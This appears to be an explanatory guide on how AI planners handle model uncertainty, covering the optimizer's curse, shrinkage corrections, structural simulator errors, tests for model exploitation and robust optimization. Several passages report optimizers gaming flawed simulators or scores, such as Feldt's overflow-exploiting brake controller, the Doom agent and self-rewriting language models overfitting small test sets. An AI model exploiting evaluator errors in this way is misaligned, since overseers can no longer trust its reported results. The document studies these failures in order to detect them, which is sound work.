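# How AI planners should convey model uncertainty when recommending high-stakes plans

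## Why the plan that scores best in a simulator tends to disappoint

An AI advisor, or planner, searches over possible plans and recommends one to a person who decides. A relief agency might use one to route trucks, a hospital to set a dosing schedule, or a navy to position its ships. The advisor cannot try thousands of plans in the world, so it tries them in a simulator, which is anything that predicts the outcome of a plan, such as hand-built equations, a neural network trained on past data, or a statistical estimate. Every simulator makes some errors, so the person receiving the advice needs to know how far to trust the prediction for the recommended plan. The simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the advisor picks the plan with the highest prediction, and sometimes that prediction is highest because the simulator has overestimated how well the plan would work.

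In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that breeds new candidates from the best-scoring old ones, to design software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it found nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the simulator could not store very large numbers, so a force beyond the limit rolled over to zero. The search had found controllers that applied an enormous force, which would have been disastrous on a real deck but in the simulator appeared to put no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

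Learned simulators have the same weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to dodge monsters' fireballs inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. When the researchers turned the network's randomness almost off, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained in that version usually got the perfect score of 2,100 there, but then did worse in the actual game than an agent moving at random. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports a similar failure in a recent planning agent for mazes and small games. The agent's learned model predicted that the chosen plan would succeed, but the plan failed when the agent carried it out.

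### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

Strictly, a plan is a fixed course of action, such as sending twelve trucks up the northern road on Monday. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as taking the northern road unless the river is above three metres. The problem is the same for both, so "plan" here means either.

Most simulators already account for chance. One for the relief trucks might set the probability of rain at 30% and average the results over wet and dry days. Model uncertainty, however, is doubt about whether the simulator's predictions are correct. The real chance of rain might be 60%, or a washed-out bridge might matter more than rain in a simulator that doesn't include bridges.

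Those two faults need different fixes. The wrong chance of rain is a parameter error, a bad number in an otherwise sound simulator, and someone can correct it by checking the weather records. The missing bridge is a structural error, an error in what the simulator includes or how its parts connect, and changing the simulator's numbers would not fix it. Feldt's simulator also had a structural error, an overflow that better figures for the aircraft's weight or speed would not have removed.

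### The optimizer's curse

Even if a simulator's estimate for each plan is right on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the plan with the highest estimate will tend to disappoint. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They compare a plan's estimate with its true value, meaning the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power.

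Take three plans whose true values are all exactly 0. The simulator's estimates scatter around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each plan. The advisor picks the highest of the three, and the highest of three such draws averages 0.85. So the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets 0, though every single estimate was unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of plans:

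| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | about 2.5 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 |

The values for up to ten plans come from Smith and Winkler. The larger ones follow from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which approximates the expected maximum of n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The maximum grows slowly with n, but a computer can compare a million plans where a committee compares three. Every plan in this example is worth 0, so the extra search only increases the overestimate. In real problems a wider search also finds better plans, and the winning score combines the real improvement with the larger overestimate.

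The errors need not follow a bell curve for the top-scoring plan to be overestimated on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest estimate A and the plan that is truly best B. A's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's estimate minus B's true value. That difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. A's overestimate therefore averages zero or more, and more than zero whenever error sometimes puts the wrong plan on top.

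Average disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. If one plan is far better than the rest, luck seldom changes which plan ranks first, and the winner's estimate is close to unbiased. As the gaps between plans widen, disappointment shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported that an error in the original simulation had made the figures too low. The corrected average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 for three plans with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 for true values of −2, 0 and 2. The old figures are still in circulation, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

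The curse is also weaker when all the plans share the same errors. If the simulator has the wrong fuel price, every route's cost is off in the same direction and the ranking mostly stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good plans, each of which the analysis is equally likely to rate too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an overrated plan is chosen. If the errors always move together, that chance falls to 50% and the chosen plan's estimate is right on average. The estimate can still be far off in any one case, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

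The overestimate is easy to measure when the winner can be scored again on fresh data. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set, which serves the same purpose as the simulator here. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops reuse the same questions in every round, so the gaps include some accumulated luck that a single choice among plans would not have.

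### Pulling the estimate back

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the simulator's output as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one would have expected before the analysis. In the simplest version, true values among plans of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and the simulator's errors follow another with mean zero and variance σ². The corrected value of a plan with estimate V is then

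m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between plans. Suppose relief plans of one type score 50 on average, their true values have a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 20. Then w = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. If the search returns a plan with an estimate of 90, the corrected value is 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 58, so on average four fifths of such a plan's apparent advantage is error.

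Even an unbiased estimate can need correcting. An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same plan would average out to its true value. The decision-maker doesn't know that true value and has only one estimate, so they need to know what plans with similar estimates are worth on average. The corrected figure gives that average. If the assumed distributions are right, this holds for every plan at every estimate, so choosing the plan with the highest corrected figure adds no further bias.

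The correction can also change which plan wins. Suppose a rival to the plan at 90 is estimated at 75, but from better data, with an error of 5 instead of 20. Its weight is 100 / 125 = 0.8 and its corrected value is 70, ahead of the first plan's 58. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this situation ten thousand times with thirty imaginary charity programmes. Half had estimates four times as noisy as the other half's, with neither half better on average. The raw ranking put a noisy programme on top 93% of the time. When comparing the leading noisy programme with the leading well-measured one, it ranked the worse one higher about 70% of the time. The correction reduced this to about 25%.

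When every plan has the same prior and the same size of error, however, the correction shrinks all the estimates alike and doesn't change their order. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point for decision trees in *The optimizer's curse* (2026): the choice may be perfectly good even though the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. Hu and Tang's experiments also suggest this. They estimated the noise from a loop's own records and used it to shrink the winners' measured advantages. This brought the average to within 0.6 points of the held-out result, whereas the uncorrected average had been off by 5 points with 16 questions. But a rule for accepting rewrites that used this kind of correction did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

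### What the correction cannot reach

The formula requires τ and σ, but nobody observes either directly because nobody observes true values. Ben-Haim raises this objection by asking students, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions, which give the exact form of a distribution). titotal adds that planners also need to know how far the errors are shared and whether extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, and reports that, for similar reasons, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction. GiveWell does discount shaky evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes, which rests mainly on one experiment, by 0.13.

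A wrong σ can make the correction badly wrong. If the analyst in the relief example had believed the error was 5 when it was 20, the corrected value of the plan that scored 90 would have been 82 instead of 58. The simulator's own estimate of its error doesn't reliably solve this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among the common failures of learned simulators, reporting low uncertainty in regions where their predictions are wrong.

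Even with a perfect σ, the correction would not account for structural errors, because it treats errors as random draws that average zero. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example that can be checked by hand. If t is read as a dose between 0 and 1, the true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak near the top of the range and then drops to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data, spread evenly over all doses, and fits the line "benefit = βt". If the peak is 100 and lies at t = 0.99, the best-fitting slope is 99.5. The line fits well, with a root-mean-square error below 6 points over the whole range. But it is highest at t = 1, so the planner recommends the full dose, with a predicted benefit of 99.5 and a real benefit of 0.

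No other slope would help, because any positive slope leads to the full dose and any negative slope to no dose, and both are worth 0. More data would produce the same line. So would the usual safeguard of choosing the plan with one half of the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half. The Bayesian correction does nothing if the analyst takes σ from the scatter in the data, because that scatter is zero, so w is 1 and the 99.5 stays the same.

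A fall from 100 to 0 in the last hundredth of the range is contrived, and Bastani and colleagues admit that it might be unlikely in practice. But they argue that real plans vary in many dimensions, which leaves far more room for small pockets where the model is badly wrong. They tested this on an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, and built it so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignment and to score it, gave estimated gains of around 60% even though no gain was possible. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75%. The test doesn't show that those real gains are zero, and one of the teams has since established that there are gains, using methods that need no predictive model. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that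 reported a benefit from optimized decisions, 53 used the standard method to measure it, and 35 scored the plan with the same model that had chosen it.

Structural error is often largest for the plans that a search returns. People build and check a simulator with ordinary plans in mind, while a search looks for whatever scores high. Lehman and colleagues describe a group of physicists who searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at a single point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A learned simulator is unchecked far from its training data, and according to Ha and Schmidhuber, that is usually where a policy that looks good in the model fails.

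Model exploitation occurs when a simulator's errors lead a planner to prefer one plan over another that is better in reality. Only the order of the plans matters, so a simulator that overrates every plan by 20 points is inaccurate but not exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the term by this reversal of order and proves that exploitation is close to unavoidable when the planner has a large set of policies to choose from.

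An advisor can respond by changing which plan it picks, what it says about the plan, or both. Reporting the relief plan's score as 58 when the simulator gave 90 changes only what the advisor says, while passing over that plan for the better-documented rival changes its choice. Robust optimization, pessimism and quantilization mainly affect the choice. An explicit account of what the simulator leaves out affects what the advisor says, and it is the only one of the four methods that could tell the decision-maker about the missing bridge.

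## Testing whether a plan depends on the simulator's errors

Suppose the relief agency's advisor recommends a new plan that scores 90 in the simulator, where last year's plan scores 60. If the new plan is really worth 50 and last year's is worth 60, the simulator has ranked them in the wrong order, and the agency should reuse last year's plan. An analyst can check for such a reversal before the agency acts. Most of the tests need a comparison plan, such as last year's, because a single plan's score cannot reveal a wrong ranking.

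### Why some plans are always in the wrong order

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the formal definition of such a reversal involves two policies, π and π′. Write J for a policy's value in reality and Ĵ for its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if, for some pair of available policies,

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that a large set of policies contains such a pair unless the simulator gives every policy the same value or puts them all in the right order. A set counts as "large" here if it contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small changes in the probabilities of its actions. For example, a planner has such a set if it can choose any probability between 40% and 60% of taking the northern road, and has similar freedom in every other situation.

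The proof treats policies as points on a map and value as height. At each point, reality and the simulator each have an uphill direction. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small step goes up in the simulator and down in reality, so the simulator ranks the policies at its two ends in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, they agree everywhere, because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The simulator then ranks every policy correctly. Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't prevent such reversals, since the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin.

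This result has limits. The two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order may differ by a trivial amount, and the planner's chosen policy need not be one of them. The theorem doesn't cover a short list of fixed plans, which a flawed simulator may well rank correctly, although nobody has found general conditions that guarantee this. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, while river levels and truck positions vary continuously. Still, analysts shouldn't expect to certify an imperfect simulator for every plan an advisor might find, so they have to test the plan it did find.

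### Re-score the plan in another simulator

The analyst runs the recommended plan, unchanged, and last year's plan in a simulator that the search never used. The recommended plan fails the test if its score drops much more than the score of last year's plan. For example, if it falls from 90 to 55 while last year's plan falls from 60 to 58, its lead came from something peculiar to the original simulator. If both scores fall by 20, the second simulator is merely harsher.

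Rerunning a plan in the simulator used to make it can't show whether the plan depends on that simulator's errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots (usually called world models), explains that a model used to train a policy cannot certify it, because training has already fitted the policy to the errors an audit would need to find.

The second simulator needs checking too. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a learned simulator on eight robot-control policies whose success rates in a standard simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The learned simulator ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A rival learned simulator misranked several policies and underestimated the success rates of the three best by 12 to 18 points. If the rival were used as the second simulator, a good plan would appear to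 fail the test. The analyst should therefore start by running a few plans with known results through the second simulator to see how large a drop is normal.

If the simulators disagree about which plan is better, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because two simulators that both leave out the bridge will both approve a plan that crosses it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges. An error that every judge shares moves the panel's average without causing disagreement, so low disagreement shows only that the judges are consistent with each other.

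Averaging simulators reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If n simulators have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single simulator. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces the variance by only 15%, equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent models. Errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to averaging about 2.1 independent people. Simulators differ from forecasters, but the errors of simulators that share equations or training data could easily be as closely correlated as those of the language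 models.

Buying the second simulator from a different supplier may not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially dependent, and using a different provider or design did not guarantee independence. A better check uses a simulator with different assumptions, such as a hand-built flood model to check a simulator trained on delivery records. The analyst should then list the assumptions that both simulators still share, since their agreement is not evidence that those assumptions are correct. In the dosing example from Bastani and colleagues, the second simulator fitted the same straight line to fresh data, so it still assumed a linear relationship.

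### Change the inputs slightly

Next, the analyst makes small changes that shouldn't matter much, such as 5% more rain or a convoy that leaves an hour late. If the recommended plan's score drops sharply while the comparison plan's barely changes, either the recommended plan really is that fragile, which makes it a poor choice in a flood, or the search has found a narrow set of conditions where the simulator is wrong.

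The plan can also depend on the search's random starting point. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same search three times, with the same learned simulator, on 50 tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Each run solved between 68% and 80% of the tasks, but 48% of the tasks were solved in some runs and not in others. If restarting the search gives the relief agency a quite different plan with nearly the same score, the score is a poor reason to prefer either plan.

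Passing this test in the original simulator means little, because a simulator can be wrong over a wide area and still be smooth there. In the dosing example, the straight line predicts that the benefit falls only from 99.5 at the full dose to 98.5 at a dose of 0.99, while the real benefit rises from 0 to 100. *WorldGym* (2025) reports a related failure in a learned simulator of robot tasks. The simulator significantly overestimated how well a robot policy performed after the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions. The altered plans should therefore also be run in the second simulator.

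### Check whether past data cover the plan

For each step of the plan, the analyst counts past cases in which someone took a similar action in similar conditions. The plan fails the test if its advantage comes from steps with few or no precedents, because there is little or no data to check the simulator's predictions for those steps.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. In one task, Push-T, a planner uses a learned simulator to work out how a small disc should push a T-shaped block into position. The researchers compared a search that returns the average of its best-scoring candidates with one that returns the single best-scoring candidate. They ran each search in two versions, one that chose every movement separately and one that repeated each chosen movement five times. The figures in the table are medians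 that measure distance from the goal, so lower is better.

| What the search returns | Movements | Moves outside the training range | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Successes in 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best | Separate | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 |
| Average of the best | Repeated | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 |
| Single best | Separate | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 |
| Single best | Repeated | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 |

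The predicted costs in the last two rows are almost equal, so the simulator's score gave hardly any sign that one version was much worse. The share of moves outside the training range did. Averaging seems to offer some protection because it pulls an extreme candidate that the simulator overrates back towards the others, whereas a search that returns only the top-scoring candidate can select the extreme one.

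A plan can stay inside the range and still cost much more than predicted, as the plans in the top row did. Checking each variable separately can also miss a gap. For example, the agency's records might include many heavy trucks and many flooded roads but no heavy truck on a flooded road. Some planning methods automatically penalize thin coverage, but even with a simple count, an analyst can see which steps to question.

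### Plot both scores against search effort

The analyst reruns the search with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate plans, and plots the winning plan's score from each run in both the original simulator and the second one. The warning sign is that the original score keeps rising after the second has levelled off or begun to fall, because the extra search is then finding errors in the original simulator instead of better plans. A widening gap between the two curves is not enough, since the optimizer's curse alone will tend to produce one.

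Liu and colleagues made this comparison for the maze robot, using actual outcomes in place of a second simulator. Their search starts from random plans and improves them in small steps. The actual error, a measure of how far the robot ended from its target, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

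The same simulator was better at ranking plans from past recordings than plans from the long search. The researchers gave it sets of eight plans and checked how often its top-rated plan was the best, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The figure was 27% for the recorded plans and 12% for plans from the long search. A developer who validates a simulator on ordinary plans may therefore get good results that don't carry over to the plans an advisor recommends.

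Extra search often helps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared a single plan chosen from 9,000 candidates with a method that replanned as it went but scored only 1,920 candidates in total. On Push-T, the larger search succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 36.1%. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit depends on the task. With a search four times larger, successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they fell from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the predicted cost fell on 108 of the 112 tasks. With another learned simulator, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference small enough to be chance.

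A wider search can also affect safety and performance differently. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, gave two standard search methods 128 times as many samples on a task in which a simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. One method earned more reward, and its safety violation rate barely changed, from 23% to 24%. The other earned slightly less, and its violation rate rose from 18% to 26%. These rates come from one learned simulator and about 120 episodes per method, so the increase may be noise. It is still a reason to plot safety separately from the overall score.

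*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, calls optimization against a simulator the most stringent test of its reliability. It suggests that a simulator that fails this test may still be useful for ranking plans over short periods. An analyst who uses the second simulator's curve to decide when to stop searching is also using that simulator to select the plan, so the final plan needs a fresh check.

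### Shorten the planning horizon

A simulator predicts a long plan by feeding each prediction into the next, so errors can build up. The analyst reruns the search over a shorter period, such as 10 days instead of 30, and compares the recommendations. The plan is suspect if its first few days change, or if it beats last year's plan only because of gains predicted for the final weeks.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can look before serious reversals become possible. It uses two quantities:

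- δ is the simulator's largest one-step error. For any situation and action, compare the simulator's probability for any set of possible next states with the true probability. δ is the biggest difference that occurs anywhere.
- ε is the size of reversal that the user will tolerate, on a scale where each step earns between 0 and 1. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator.

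No such reversal can occur up to a horizon of

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = [2 + √400] / 2 = 11 effective steps. The formula assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is less than 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so 11 effective steps correspond to a γ of about 0.91.

An example adapted from the paper's proof shows where the 11 comes from. The agency earns 1 for each day its convoy is running. One road is safe, and the other carries a 1% chance each day of losing the convoy, after which the agency earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe road is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. A simulator that swaps the two roads is wrong by only one percentage point at each step, but in it the risky road is worth exactly 1 more than the safe one. With an effective horizon of 101,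 the safe road is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5, so the agency loses half the value if it plans with the same simulator.

The paper also gives a simpler, more conservative rule: any effective horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. In this case, the limit is 10. Under this rule, planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a simulator with one hundredth of the one-step error.

The formula is hard to use directly. Calculating δ requires the true probabilities, so it is rarely known. δ is also a worst case over every situation, including those that no sensible plan would reach, so a single structural error can make the formula useless. If the simulator assigns probability 1 to trucks crossing a bridge that no longer exists, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2 steps. Like the theorem, the formula assumes finitely many states and actions. Beyond H, a serious reversal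 is possible but not inevitable.

Other papers also support using shorter horizons with weaker simulators. *POMRL* (2022) restates a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues that the best planning horizon is shorter when the model is learned from little data, even if the user cares about the longer term. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon without changing the learned simulator and found that longer planning was not always better.

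Younger compared the return predicted by the hazard-avoiding robot's simulator with the return the robot received. Across four planning methods, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. This is weak evidence that errors build up, because the simulators also differed between horizons. Some of the overestimate also came from how Younger's system estimates the value of everything after the plan ends. The longer horizons were safer in practice, so a growing gap doesn't prove that the shorter plan is better.

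Shortening the horizon can itself cause failures. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the simulated period, even with a perfect simulator. If repairing a bridge takes 20 days and helps only once it is finished, a 10-day search will find no benefit in including it. A changed recommendation therefore shows that the later predictions matter and deserve a closer look, but the longer plan may still be right.

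Measuring the simulator's accuracy over a single step can't replace this test. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned simulator on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three for reaching distant goals.

### Tell a poor search from a poor simulator

A recommended plan can also be bad because the search overlooked a better one. The agency then needs a better search, whereas a simulator that ranks plans wrongly needs repair. One way to tell these problems apart is to run a different search method with the same simulator, scoring rule and number of trials. If the new method avoids a failure, the simulator did not make that failure unavoidable.

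Yin and colleagues did this with three published simulators that take actions in blocks of five. The standard search draws each of the five actions at random separately, so they partly cancel out and the search seldom tries a sustained movement in one direction. Their version draws one action and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 attempts, this reduced failures from 135 to 61, a drop of 55% with a lower 95% confidence limit of 38%. The drop was 74% on two navigation tasks and 34% on Push-T.

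An even better search might avoid more of the failures, so 55% is a minimum estimate of the share due to search. But the researchers count a failure as a search error if another method could have avoided it, even when the search strayed outside the training data and returned an overrated plan. The simulator may have been wrong in some of the 74 cases too. In the 24 Push-T tasks in the table, though, the standard search never left the training range.

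Jia and colleagues use a more direct test, which requires a plan that is known to work. They score this plan in the simulator. If it scores better than everything the search tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the simulator has ranked a failed plan at least as high as a good one, and a larger search is unlikely to fix that. The search caused 29 of the 34 failures on Push-T, while the simulator caused all 67 on Metaworld. This matches their earlier result that a larger search helped on Push-T but not on Metaworld.

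They also checked whether the Metaworld failures came from the scoring rule, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. The rule separated successes from failures well when applied to the states the robot actually reached, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.54 when applied to the simulator's predictions of those states, so the problem was the predictions rather than the rule.

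Leaving the simulator out worked better on Metaworld. Averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the simulator choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. Without information about where the robot's hand should end up, averaging solved only 13. A relief agency could try the known-plan test by simulating a past flood in which its plan worked.

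### Repair the simulator and test again

When the simulator is at fault, its failures can show what to correct. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner for a robot arm that has to pick up and move a cube. One of their two learned simulators sometimes predicted that the cube had attached to the arm when the arm had missed it. The researchers ran the trained planner and retrained both it and the simulator on the results, including the failures. The false grasps became much less common.

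After retraining, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the simulator that had shown the false grasps, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so the researchers also report a "hard" score, the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that a planner gains. With the second simulator, this score rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it, and that they don't yet know when it will recur.

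Their repair depends on trying plans and watching some fail. A failure does little harm when a robot is handling a cube, but a relief agency can't send out convoys to discover which bridges are down. It may have to choose a plan while some of the simulator's errors remain.

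## Robust optimization and the worst case within stated limits

Robust optimization is a way to find a plan that still works when the simulator's numbers are somewhat wrong. Someone gives the planner a range of possible values for each uncertain number, rather than a single best estimate. The planner then compares plans by their worst result within those ranges.

Suppose a depot has to supply 200 villages after a flood, and the simulator forecasts that each village will need 100 relief kits. A planner that relies on the forecast alone stocks 20,000. If the total need is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, the depot runs out about half the time. Given a range of 80 to 120 kits per village, a robust planner stocks more. The size of the extra stock depends on which combinations of forecast errors the plan has to cover.

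### The robust counterpart

Write x for the plan and ζ (zeta) for the uncertain numbers. An ordinary planner sets ζ to its best estimate and minimizes the cost f(x, ζ), subject to limits of the form g(x, ζ) ≤ 0, such as not promising more kits than the depot holds. The robust counterpart of that problem is:

minimize t, subject to f(x, ζ) ≤ t and g(x, ζ) ≤ 0 for every ζ in U.

The uncertainty set U contains every combination of values under which the plan must work. The plan's cost cannot exceed t for any combination in U.

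In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) list three assumptions behind this definition:

- The planner fixes every decision before learning the true values.
- The decision-maker answers for the results only if the true values lie in U.
- The plan may not break any limit while the values lie in U.

The first assumption makes a plan more cautious than necessary if the agency can send a second convoy later. The second gives whoever chooses U considerable power, because that choice determines which failures the plan is allowed to have.

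The definition also covers only parameter errors. Even a very large U leaves out structural errors such as the missing bridge.

### Three shapes of uncertainty set

"For every ζ in U" usually means infinitely many conditions. When the limits are linear, the planner can replace them with the original condition plus a safety term. Suppose a limit requires Σaⱼxⱼ ≤ b, where each xⱼ is a non-negative quantity in the plan and each coefficient aⱼ may be off by up to δⱼ. The planner uses the best estimates of the aⱼ and adds a safety term for the worst combination of errors that U allows. In the depot example, every δⱼ is 20 and every xⱼ is 1, since each village counts once.

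| Uncertainty set | Errors the plan must survive | Safety term | Extra kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Every number at its worst at once | Σδⱼxⱼ | 4,000 |
| Ellipsoidal, Ω = 3.03 | Any errors whose combined size stays under a limit | Ω√(Σδⱼ²xⱼ²) | 860 |
| Budgeted, Γ = 34 | Any 34 numbers at their worst, the rest as forecast | Sum of the 34 largest δⱼxⱼ | 680 |

An interval set allows every number to take its worst value at once, so the depot has to hold 24,000 kits. This is the safest and most expensive of the three. If the villages' errors are independent, 200 simultaneous worst cases are extremely unlikely.

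An ellipsoidal set limits the errors jointly. Each error is divided by its maximum and squared, and the square root of the sum must be at most Ω. One village can be far off only if the others are closer to their forecasts. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, derive the set from probability. If the errors follow a bell curve and each δⱼ is a standard deviation, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Ω²/2). The same bound holds when δⱼ is the largest possible error, provided that the errors are independent and each is as likely to be a given amount too high as too low. An Ω of 3.03 keeps the chance to 1%, and 5.24 keeps it to about one in a million.

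Bertsimas and Sim (2004) proposed the budgeted set. Its parameter Γ (gamma) is the number of coefficients that may take their worst values together, and the planner doesn't need to know which ones. With Γ = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, and with Γ = n, the total number of uncertain coefficients, it is back to the interval set. A plan protected against Γ errors will usually survive even if more than Γ numbers are wrong, because some errors are too high and others too low. For independent, symmetric errors, the chance of breaking the limit is at most

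exp(−Γ²/2n).

With n = 200 and Γ = 34, this bound gives 5.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take a Γ of 43. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, which is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. By that bound, a Γ of about 34 keeps the chance under 1%. The depot can therefore hold 680 spare kits instead of 4,000 and still run out less than once in a hundred floods.

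That saving depends entirely on the villages' needs varying independently. If the river rises higher than forecast, it may raise the need in every village at once. If each village then needs 120 kits, the total is 24,000 and the depot is 3,320 short. The 1% figure does not account for such a flood. When errors have a common cause, the planner should include that cause, such as the height of the river, as an uncertain number and let the villages' needs depend on it.

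### How fragile an ordinary optimum can be

Some optimal plans fail under errors far smaller than 20%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna with 40 concentric rings, choosing how strongly to weight the signal from each. The antenna was meant to respond almost evenly to signals from within 13 degrees of straight up, and as little as possible to signals from more than 20 degrees off straight up. The wanted response is about 1, and the unwanted response is called the sidelobe level.

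The researchers then simulated manufacturing errors by changing each weight at random by up to 0.1% or 2%. The table gives the lowest and highest sidelobe levels among 100 simulated antennas.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
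| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

A 0.1% error can produce an unwanted response in the hundreds only if the rings' separate contributions are enormous and almost exactly cancel. Nothing in the ordinary search discouraged such cancellation, since its simulator treated every weight as exact. The robust versions discourage it because large weights make the safety term large. The robust designs score worse in simulation, at 0.065 and 0.110 against 0.018 for the ordinary design, so a planner that ranked designs by simulated score would reject both.

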